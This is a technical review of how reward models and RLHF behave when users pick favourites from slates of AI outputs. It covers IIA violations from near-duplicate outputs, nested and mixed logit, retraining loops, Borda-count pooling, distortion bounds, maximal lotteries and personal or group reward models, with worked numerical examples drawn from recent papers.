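Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, show that near-copies can lead standard reward learning to prefer the wrong outputs. They compare Luce's rule with two more general models. In the first, a soft choice model, each type of user follows Luce's rule with its own rewards. The second, a dichotomy model, has two types of user and two categories of message, and each user picks at random among the messages in their favourite category.

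Suppose 60 per cent of users like category 1, 40 per cent like category 2, and the slate holds two messages from category 1 and one from category 2. The two messages from category 1 split its picks evenly, so the three pick probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A reward model based on Luce's rule can match these probabilities only if it gives the message from category 2 a higher reward than the other two, by $\ln(4/3) \approx 0.29$. If the slate held one message from each category, the same users' picks would give category 1 the higher reward, by $\ln(3/2) \approx 0.41$.

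For randomly drawn slates, the outcome depends on how many candidates of each category there are. A reward model that starts with equal rewards will lower the reward of category 1 if that category's share of the picks is smaller than its share of the candidates. If the base model draws category 1 with probability $\zeta$, then in slates that contain both categories its average share of the candidates is

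$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K}.$$

Xu and colleagues prove that for slates of three or more, if the fraction of users who prefer category 1 is below $F(\zeta)$, the trained policy produces only category 2 given enough data. For pairs, $F$ is always 1/2, so the category that most users prefer wins. For slates of four, $F(0.8) = 0.66$, so a category that 60 per cent of users prefer loses. The risk is to models that already produce the popular category most of the time.

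In their simulations, 60 per cent of users prefer category 1, and the base model draws it 80 per cent of the time. Policies trained on large sets of pairs almost always produced category 1, while those trained on larger slates almost always produced category 2. This happened both with a separate reward model and with DPO.

The complete takeover occurs partly because they multiply the reward in the policy objective by the number of picks in the dataset, which makes the KL penalty negligible as data accumulate. For slates of four, the fitted reward favours category 2 by about 0.30. In the usual objective with $\beta$ fixed at 1, this difference would still move the policy in the wrong direction, but it would raise category 2 only from 20 to 25 per cent of outputs.

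Some methods fail even when users choose between only two candidates. Inclusive learning, which is meant to reflect the range of preferences in a population, treats the log-probability of each message as its reward. If users prefer category 1 by 60 to 40, each of its messages must become 1.5 times as probable as each message in category 2. With 10 messages in category 1 and 100 in category 2, category 1 then has a total probability of $15/(15+100)$, or 13 per cent. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because a long answer has many more equivalent wordings than a short one.

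They also tested a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. They built two training sets of 800 slates each. Every slate had one GPT-3.5 answer, along with one GPT-4 answer in the first set and three in the second. GPT-4 also served as the annotators. They told it to look for a concise answer 30 per cent of the time and an informative one 70 per cent of the time, and it picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70 per cent of slates in both sets.

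On 1,000 new pairs, the reward model trained on pairs identified the preferred answer about 70 per cent of the time. The model trained on slates of four was right less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. As in the three-message example, the similar answers split the picks, so each GPT-4 answer received about 23 per cent and the single GPT-3.5 answer about 30 per cent.

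The paper reports one prompt, though it mentions similar results for others, and the simulated annotators were designed to have two opposed tastes. The result also depends on the fixed ratio of one to three. If more than 75 per cent of the picks had gone to GPT-4, even the misspecified fit would have ranked its answers higher. The experiment therefore shows that the failure can occur in a real network, but not how often it occurs with human users.

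Xu and colleagues leave designing a remedy to future work. They suggest that splitting each pick into pairs might be more robust, but it doesn't help in their three-message example, because the user still saw all three messages when choosing. In the split pairs, the message from category 2 beats each message from category 1 by 0.4 to 0.3, which gives the same wrong reward difference of $\ln(4/3)$.

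### Copies elsewhere in the dataset

Even when users see only two outputs at a time, copies can distort the fitted rewards through the other comparisons in the dataset. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a learning method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-duplicate of an existing output barely changes the learned rewards. They prove that the standard fit, maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model with a small penalty on large rewards, lacks this property.

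When users differ and no single reward function can match all the pairwise win rates, the fit ranks outputs by their average win rate against everything else in the dataset. Suppose that users prefer dusk to storm 60 per cent of the time, storm to day 80 per cent and dusk to day 65 per cent. Dusk has an average win rate of 62.5 per cent and storm 60, so dusk ranks first. Adding a copy of the daytime view raises storm's average to 66.7 per cent but dusk's to only 63.3, so storm now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

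Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving less weight to outputs that have close neighbours. They represent each output as a point in a space of features. An output's weight is the fraction of the space closer to it than to any other output in the dataset, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two outputs' weights. In one of their examples, three points in a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third point gives that pair a combined weight of 0.42 and leaves the other two points with 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust if similar outputs have similar rewards for every user.

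In a case study, GPT-4o-mini described Paris and also simulated three kinds of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. Adding near-copies of descriptions changed the topic with the highest standard reward from romance to art, while the weighted rewards stayed about the same. Procaccia and colleagues say they don't know how common such near-copies are in practice. Their theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair, but a newly generated answer usually appears in only one.

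The weighting would not correct the rewards in the three-message example. The two similar messages would each count for less, but their rewards would still be 0.3 to 0.4 lower than the third's. A developer who wants to learn from larger slates needs a different model of how users choose.

### Nested and mixed logit

Nested logit keeps most of the convenience of Luce's rule but puts similar candidates into groups, called nests. Feng and colleagues describe it as a random utility model whose extreme-value noises are correlated. A candidate that a user happens to like more than expected then tends to have group members that the user also likes more than expected. For a candidate $x_k$ in group $B$,

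$$P(x_k) = \frac{V_B^{\lambda}}{\sum_C V_C^{\lambda}} \times \frac{e^{r(x_k)/\lambda}}{V_B}, \qquad V_B = \sum_{x_j \in B} e^{r(x_j)/\lambda},$$

where the sum over $C$ covers all groups in the slate. The first fraction is the probability of choosing the group and the second is the probability of choosing $x_k$ within it. The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the formula is Luce's rule, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0, identical copies together count as one candidate.

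In the pet example, $n$ equally good cats have a group weight of $n^\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1/2$, one dog among three cats gets 37 per cent of the picks, compared with 25 per cent under Luce's rule and 50 per cent if users choose the animal first. Across all slates of four, dogs get 13.3 per cent of picks.

A developer needs to know which candidates belong together before fitting the model. This is obvious for pets, but for most prompts someone would have to label the candidates or cluster their embeddings, and choosing a threshold is again a problem. The data must also contain slates with different mixes of groups. If users pick the dog 37 per cent of the time from a slate of one dog and three equally good cats, then $\lambda$ is about 1/2. $\lambda$ can be estimated from pairs only if rewards differ within a group, in which case the model predicts sharper choices between two cats than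 the results of each cat against a dog would suggest.

Nested logit could also be used to train a policy directly. Tang and Feng mention it as a random utility model but work out their method only for Luce's rule and the Mallows model. DPO's constant $\beta \ln Z$ would still cancel, since adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the nested probabilities. The loss would need the group labels as well as the policy's probabilities.

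Mixed logit applies Luce's rule to each user but lets rewards vary across the population:

$$P(x_k) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{e^{r(x_k \mid z)}}{\sum_j e^{r(x_j \mid z)}}\right],$$

where $z$ is the user's type. This is the soft choice model of Xu and colleagues. Each user satisfies IIA, but the population need not. If half of users care only for cats and half only for dogs, dogs again make up 17.2 per cent of picks from slates of four. Those pooled picks are identical to the picks of users who each toss a coin between the animals. An analyst can tell the two apart by following individuals, since a dog lover picks the dog every time.

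Mixed logit needs many picks from the same people, or slates varied enough to separate the types of user. Pairwise win rates alone may not be enough to determine even the average reward. If half of users are indifferent between two pictures and the rest strongly prefer the first, the first wins about 75 per cent of the time whether the strong preference is a reward difference of 10 or 20. The average difference is 5 in one case and 10 in the other. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with two users and two outputs, any learning method can miss the average reward by an arbitrarily large amount.

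*Community Alignment*, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons with many conversations per person, comes closer to these requirements. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) explain that they avoided independent sampling because it rarely produced the contrasts they needed. Across 21 language models, slates of four independent samples contained an answer reflecting traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average, and one reflecting survival values, which stress economic and physical security, 30 per cent of the time. Asking a single model to write four answers with diverse values in one go raised these figures to 60 and 53 per cent. The added variety makes preferences easier to learn, but the candidates are no longer independent draws, so the earlier formula for the picked distribution doesn't apply.

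### Do people choose this way?

There is little direct evidence on how the rest of a slate changes people's choices among AI outputs. The closest recent human experiment used foods. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) showed participants a target food and asked them to choose the most similar of four others. Other participants answered the same question with one of the four removed. The researchers drew 100 such sets at random rather than selecting foods to produce a violation. Both statistical tests rejected IIA (p = 0.00002 and p = 0.0056). Judging similarity is a different task from picking a favourite picture, but the result suggests that violations don't require specially constructed slates.

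Psychologists have also documented context effects, in which the slate changes how people value a candidate. *DeepHalo* (2026) describes two. In the similarity effect, a candidate loses appeal when a similar one appears. In the decoy effect, a clearly worse candidate makes the one that beats it more attractive. Adding a badly drawn dusk view, for example, might lead users to pick the good one more often. Nested and mixed logit can't represent the decoy effect, because in both models an extra candidate never raises another's chance of being picked.

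Recent tests on AI outputs often use software as the judge. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) asked Llama 3 models to rank three responses, then replaced the third and checked whether the order of the first two reversed. These tests are relevant when a model does the picking, but they are not evidence about people. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) studied human annotators, who failed to notice when researchers had swapped their stated preferences. This suggests that people's picks are unstable regardless of which responses they are choosing between.

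The logs of Stable Diffusion slates from Discord would allow a more direct test of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). For any two pictures in a slate, chance alone determines whether the slate also contains a near-copy of the second. If the odds of users choosing the first picture over the second change when the near-copy is present, IIA fails for those users.

### What still works without IIA

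With slates of two, there is no third candidate to affect the choice, and the picked distribution depends only on each output's chance of beating a fresh draw. Feng and colleagues show that random utility models and the broader classes they study all coincide when there are two alternatives. Xu and colleagues accept that the flaw is not pronounced when a reward model is fitted to pairs, which is the usual practice. They direct their criticism at larger slates and some newer algorithms.

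A misspecified rule can also predict well on slates like those it was fitted to. Suppose a developer fits Luce's rule to picks from the pet model, where users actually choose the animal first. The fitted rule gives dogs a weight of about 2.5 relative to cats and exactly reproduces dogs' overall share of picks, 17.2 per cent. Of the slates with both animals, 85 per cent contain a single dog. On these, the rule predicts that users pick the dog 46 per cent of the time, close to the true 50. This could be accurate enough for a developer who only wants to forecast picks from the same model.

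The forecast goes wrong when the slates change. For a slate of one cat and one dog, the fitted rule predicts that the dog wins 72 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 50. If retraining raised the model's share of dogs to 40 per cent, the rule would predict that dogs make up 57 per cent of picks, when the true figure would be 45. It would also predict that dogs eventually displace cats, whereas the real loop settles at an even mix. Testing a reward model on slates from the original generator wouldn't reveal this error.

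### When users keep nothing

Users may also reject the whole slate. If "none of these" has weight $w_0$ and users follow Luce's rule, they pick a candidate with probability $S/(S + w_0)$, where $S$ is the total weight of the candidates. A good slate is therefore more likely than a poor one to add a pick to the data.

Within a single prompt, this brings the picks closer to the RLHF optimum. The probability that a user keeps output $x$ is

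$$K\,p(x)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x) + \sum_{j=2}^{K} w(X_j) + w_0}\right].$$

When $w_0$ is very large, the denominator is close to $w_0$ in every slate. The kept outputs are then distributed in proportion to $p(x)\,w(x)$, the same exponential tilt that otherwise requires very large slates. For lighthouses in slates of four with $w_0 = 6$, users keep something about half the time, and storms make up 21.6 per cent of picks instead of 18.7. With $w_0 = 60$, storms reach 24.3 per cent, close to the limit of 25, but users keep something from about one slate in ten, so the developer has many more discarded slates.

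Rejecting whole slates changes the mix of prompts in the dataset. Suppose half of all requests are for lighthouses and half for butterflies, and users keep something from half of the lighthouse slates but only a fifth of the butterfly slates. Lighthouses then make up 71 per cent of the training examples. Ordinary RLHF would leave the mix of prompts unchanged.

*Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (2026) measured a similar loss in image generation, using accept-or-reject decisions instead of a choice of favourite. Of 2,000 prompts, 19.6 per cent had no accepted image in four attempts and contributed nothing to the training data. Most of these prompts involved position, colour attribution or counting, where choosing among samples mattered most at test time. For 48 per cent of the contributing prompts, all four images were accepted, so selection removed nothing. Prompts with acceptance rates between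 25 and 50 per cent supplied 77 per cent of the gain from best-of-4 but only 27 per cent of the data. Models trained on selected images had scores indistinguishable from those of models trained on randomly chosen images.

Some interfaces record what the user does instead of picking a candidate. Xu and colleagues mention software that suggests replies to customer service agents, who can send a suggestion or write their own reply. If the developer trains on the replies that agents wrote, the hard prompts stay in the dataset, and the model can learn answers it would never have generated.

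## When users want different things

Most of the calculations so far give every user the same reward function, so two people who pick different lighthouses differ only in their noise. But real tastes persist, and someone who dislikes storms will dislike every storm in this slate and the next. Mixed logit models a population of such people, and their pooled picks also have a simple limit as the slate grows.

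### The average of everyone's tilts

Write $w_z$ for the weights of a user of type $z$. When slates are very large, this user's picks approach the base distribution tilted by their own reward. A dataset of picks mixes all the users together, so its distribution is the average

$$p_\infty(x) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{p(x)\,w_z(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[w_z(y)]}\right].$$

The formula divides each user's weights by that user's mean before averaging. Users who pick more often count for more in the average.

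Suppose a model draws outputs A and B equally often. Half the users give A and B weights of 4 and 1, and the other half give them 1 and 16.

| Distribution | Share of A |
|---|---|
| Picks of the first group | 0.800 |
| Picks of the second group | 0.059 |
| All picks | 0.429 |
| Base tilted by average weight (2.5 and 8.5) | 0.227 |
| Base tilted by average reward (ln 2 and ln 4) | 0.333 |

The last row is the RLHF optimum at $\beta = 1$ for the users' average reward. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) takes average utility as its target and cites John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Under that theorem, social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both obey the standard axioms for choice under risk, and society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. The picks do fairly well by that standard here, falling only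 0.020 short of the best value, 1.099. But the comparison assumes that one unit of reward means the same for everyone, whereas picks measure each person's reward relative to their own noise.

The average-weight formula comes from *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, which gives every candidate its own independent noise. To fit the example into that model, the user's type would have to change from one candidate to the next, as if a different member of the public scored each thumbnail. All the scores would then count towards one total, and the copies of B scored by the second group would make up 73 per cent of it. When one person judges a whole slate, they apply the same taste to every candidate, so their large scores are weighed only against their own other scores.

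The average-weight formula also gives different predictions for users who behave identically. Adding $\ln 10$ to both of the first group's rewards doesn't change their picks, but raises the predicted share of A from 0.227 to 0.612.

As users become more decisive, the average of their tilts turns into a vote in which everyone keeps their favourite. In the example, A's share becomes one half. Voting theorists call this rule random dictatorship, because it amounts to drawing a voter at random and following their first choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a strategyproof rule, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, suggest that language models resemble a random dictatorship even before fine-tuning,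 with the people who wrote the training text as voters. The comparison fits users' picks better than training text, because each pick is one person's choice from a list.

### Lasting disagreement in the retraining loop

With one reward function, retraining on picks alone drives out everything but the best outputs. Lasting disagreement can prevent this. For very large slates, each round multiplies the share of $x$ by

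$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{w_z(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w_z]}\right],$$

which is the derivative of $\mathbb{E}_z[\ln \mathbb{E}_p[w_z]]$ with respect to $p(x)$. Statisticians use the same update to estimate the proportions of a mixture, and it never lowers this objective. The logarithm gives each user diminishing returns, so a group that the model already serves well has less influence on the next round.

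In the example, A's share settles at 36.7 per cent, whereas under the average-weight formula A would disappear. At that share, A gains as much from the first group's picks as it loses from the second group's. The loop reaches this mix from any starting mix that contains both outputs.

Slate size matters more here than it did with a single reward. With slates of four, A's share settles at 21.8 per cent. With pairs, A dies out because a rare output can gain only by winning more than half of its comparisons, and across the population A wins only 42.9 per cent of its comparisons with B. In a larger slate, a single A among several Bs still wins most of the first group's picks.

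### An owner and the public selecting in turn

In these loops, different users judge different slates. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies two parties who filter the same stream of outputs in turn. The model's owner selects outputs by Luce's rule and trains the next model on them. The public then selects from the new model's outputs by the same rule but with a different reward, and these selections join the dataset for the next round. Both rewards stay fixed, and the original data become a negligible share of the dataset.

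The long-run outcome depends on which outputs the owner and the public each like best. If the two sets of favourites are identical, the model collapses onto them, as it does with a single reward. If the sets partly overlap, only the shared favourites survive. If they have nothing in common, the owner's favourites survive and the public chooses among them, according to the paper's Theorem 4. Falahati and colleagues attribute this to the owner's advantage as first mover.

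Their equations do not support all three outcomes. One assumption sets each new model equal to the owner's selection from the previous model, so the public's selections never affect the model, and the loop would end on the owner's favourites whatever the public wanted. If the next model instead learns from the public's selections, and the slates are very large, each round multiplies the distribution by both sets of weights, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. This loop ends on the outputs with the highest sum of rewards, which gives the first two outcomes but not the third. For example, if the owner's rewards for day, dusk and storm are 3, 2 and 0, and the public's are 0, 2 and 3, dusk wins with a total of 4, although it is neither side's first choice.

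The first experiment used points in a plane. The owner and the public each had a circle of radius 1 in which their reward was highest. In every round, the owner selected 100 points, a simple statistical model fitted to them generated 200 more, and the public selected 50 of those. After 100 rounds, the points lay in the shared circle if the two circles were identical, in the overlap if they partly overlapped, and in the part of the owner's circle that the public liked best if they were separate. The order of selection may have favoured the owner, who selects last before the model is trained.

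The second experiment fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on sentences that both sides selected for length. When both wanted exactly four words, the average reached four within ten rounds. When their preferences conflicted, the model settled at around four words, but this result is harder to interpret because the paper gives two versions of what the owner wanted. In the main text, the owner wanted one to three words and the public wanted five or six, so the result was a compromise that satisfied neither side. In the plot's caption, the owner wanted three to four words, so the result satisfied the owner. Only the second version agrees with Theorem 4.

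Falahati and colleagues also state an impossibility result. Whenever the two sides have different sets of favourites, they argue, no repeated curation of this kind can have all of these properties:

- Outputs that only the owner likes best and outputs that only the public likes best both keep a positive share.
- Swapping the two reward functions leaves the final distribution unchanged.
- Every first model that can produce all outputs leads to the same final distribution.

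The wording is too broad because it covers every loop based on the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the owner judges half of the slates and the public judges the other half, with the weights from the example of A and B. With slates of four, A ends at 21.8 per cent from any start that contains both outputs, and swapping the rewards changes nothing, so this loop has all three properties. A developer who wants to preserve disagreement can therefore do better by giving the two sides separate slates than by passing everything through both filters.

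### One reward for everybody's comparisons

A single reward fitted to many people's comparisons ranks outputs by their average win rate, as in the example of the copied daytime view. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this and calls the average an output's Borda count, after a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for each rival ranked below it.

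The reason is that the best fit makes predicted wins match observed wins. If the data contain every pair equally often, then

$$\sum_{b \ne a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b))}} = \sum_{b \ne a} \Pr(a \text{ beats } b)$$

for every output $a$, where $\hat r$ is the fitted reward. An output with a higher fitted reward has a higher sum on the left, so it must also have won more often.

Borda count can differ from average utility because it depends little on how strongly users prefer one output to another. When users always choose what they like better, an output's Borda count is its average percentile in their rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US programme for low-income students. Leaving the information out helps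 these users slightly and badly harms the low-income minority, but the comparisons show only that most users prefer it left out.

The two rankings agree if each user's departures from the average utility are independent across outputs and have the same distribution for every output. A taste for storms breaks this condition because it raises a user's utility for every output with a storm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, without some such condition, no method that outputs a single ranking can always recover the order of average utilities, even from unlimited comparisons of this kind.

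Fitting a reward to pooled pairs and training directly on pooled picks can also lead to different models. In the example of A and B, the two happen to agree, since tilting the base by the pooled reward gives A 42.9 per cent, the same as its share of the picks. If the model drew A only 20 per cent of the time, tilting by the pooled reward would give A 15.8 per cent, while training on picks from very large slates would give it 25.8 per cent. The fitted reward difference stays the same when the base changes, but the picks still reflect the first group's strong preference for A.

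A developer can at least detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness data alone and 77% for harmlessness data alone, but 53% for the two combined.

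They also used the low end of each distribution as a cautious score. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response for 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to provoke one. One version of the cautious score reduced this to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Because the raters had different instructions, the test shows that the method can find conflicting goals in a dataset, but it is weaker evidence that the method can find conflicting tastes.

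### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage in the worst case. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every output and let users compare pairs by the Bradley–Terry model with sharpness $\tau$. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst possible population. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

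$$\frac{\tau}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\tau}}{1-e^{-\tau}}$$

when there are many outputs. This is 1.08 at $\tau = 1$, 2.53 at $\tau = 5$ and 5.00 at $\tau = 10$.

Their proof uses a good output that pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish from mediocre ones. Suppose that $\tau = 5$ and that 2.5 per cent of users give the good output utility 1 and every other output 0, while the rest give the good output 0 and every other output 0.01. The minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one, so every pair has a win rate of 50 per cent and the data are the same whichever output is the good one. Yet the good output has an average utility of 0.025, two and a half times the others' 0.010. Choosing another output loses only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, so distortion can be high even when users lose little.

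RLHF does worse than this bound. With no limit on KL divergence from the reference model, its distortion is at most the square of the bound, and when $\tau$ is large it is at least about $\tau$, roughly twice the bound. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in $\tau$. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, nearly all comparisons involve an output $c$ that most users love but the reference model almost never produces. The limit prevents the policy from producing $c$ much more often, so it has to choose between $a$, which most users mildly like, and $b$, which a tiny minority loves. The pooled reward mainly reflects comparisons with $c$. Because $b$ wins these slightly more often than $a$ does, the policy moves to $b$.

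Drawing slates from the model itself avoids this failure, because people then compare outputs that the model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. They know only that its distortion can still exceed the bound.

### Maximal lotteries

A different target, the maximal lottery, does reach the bound. In voting theory, a lottery is a probability distribution over the options, and a maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats. A random user prefers an output drawn from the maximal lottery to one drawn from any other distribution at least half the time, counting ties as half. In game theory, this is an equilibrium strategy for two players who each try to produce the output that users prefer. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), a family of training methods, trains a policy towards this equilibrium.

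The proof by Gölz and colleagues compares NLHF's policy with the policy $\pi^*$ that has the highest average utility. For utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, the Bradley–Terry probability satisfies

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(u-v)}} - \frac{1}{2} \;\le\; \tau\left(\frac{u}{4} - \ell v\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{1}{2\tau}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-\tau}}{1+e^{-\tau}}.$$

Let $u$ be a user's utility for an output of the NLHF policy and $v$ their utility for an output of $\pi^*$. The left side averages at least zero, because the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time. The right side is linear in both utilities, so its average depends only on the two policies' average utilities. Their ratio is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals the lower bound. The argument also works when both policies must stay within a given KL divergence of the reference model, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*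 (2026) explains that it carries over to training with a KL penalty.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries for other reasons, which they illustrate with five people choosing a colour. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Under the Borda rule, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest pooled reward although a majority likes blue best.

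| Target | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pooled reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximal lottery | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks of fully decisive users, very large slates | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

They tested the first two targets on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with 2,048 simulated comparisons in each experiment. RLHF produced red almost every time, while a method from the NLHF family produced blue. When they removed green from the options, RLHF switched to blue, and the other method still produced blue. Voting theorists would say that RLHF violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, but they use the term for a condition on how extra options affect a group's decision, not for Luce's axiom about pick probabilities.

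In a third experiment, preferences were cyclic, with each of the three colours beating one of the others and losing to the other. RLHF settled on green every time, although nothing in the data favoured it, while the NLHF method produced each colour about a third of the time. When a model is repeatedly retrained on users' picks from slates of two, cyclic preferences make its outputs swing more and more widely, so a fixed target is an advantage.

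These experiments confirm what the two methods optimise for, but they show little about ordinary training. Neither method used a KL penalty, which would have kept RLHF from moving entirely to one colour. NLHF also used win rates taken directly from the data, whereas RLHF had to learn a reward model first.

Maximal lotteries don't solve the Pell Grant problem either. If there are only two answers and most people prefer the one without the Pell Grant information, the maximal lottery always gives that one. Users' picks would keep some probability on the minority's answer, but a random student would still usually get the other.

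### Personal reward models

A model conditioned on the user can avoid the compromise. In the example of A and B, the best single policy has a value of 1.099 at $\beta = 1$. Giving each group the tilt for its own rewards raises the average value to 1.528. Averaged over both groups, these two policies produce A 42.9 per cent of the time, exactly as often as a model trained on everyone's picks. That pooled model has a value of only 1.079 because it doesn't match its outputs to the users who want them.

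A personal reward model needs many choices from one person. Estimating a single win rate to within ten percentage points requires about 100 comparisons, and Pick-a-Pic's training data contain an average of 133 per user, spread over many prompts. That is too few to estimate a separate reward for every output. A developer can instead describe each person by a few coefficients on features that all users share, but this may miss tastes that the features don't cover. If a personal model is retrained only on its own user's picks, there is no disagreement between users to keep its outputs varied, so it narrows towards that person's favourites, as in the single-reward loop.

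Grouping users is a compromise. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets groups overlap, so one person might count both as a student and as a French speaker. Training a separate policy for every combination of $G$ groups could require $2^G$ policies, each with little data. The paper's algorithm uses a single comparison per user to train one policy that takes group membership into account. It guarantees every group the distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues, plus an error that shrinks with more data.

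The error for a group falls roughly with the square root of the number of its members the developer has sampled. To estimate the preferences of a group that makes up 1 per cent of users as accurately as those of the whole population, the developer therefore needs about 100 times as many comparisons in total. The number of groups matters much less, because it affects the error only through its logarithm.

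Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured the result on held-out ratings. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF with a single policy. A language model has far more than four options, and the simulated comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry model by construction. The gain also depends on choosing groups whose members have similar tastes. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the policy is free to produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1, the best any fixed policy can achieve. If group membership is unrelated to taste, no algorithm can improve on the worst-case bound for a single policy.
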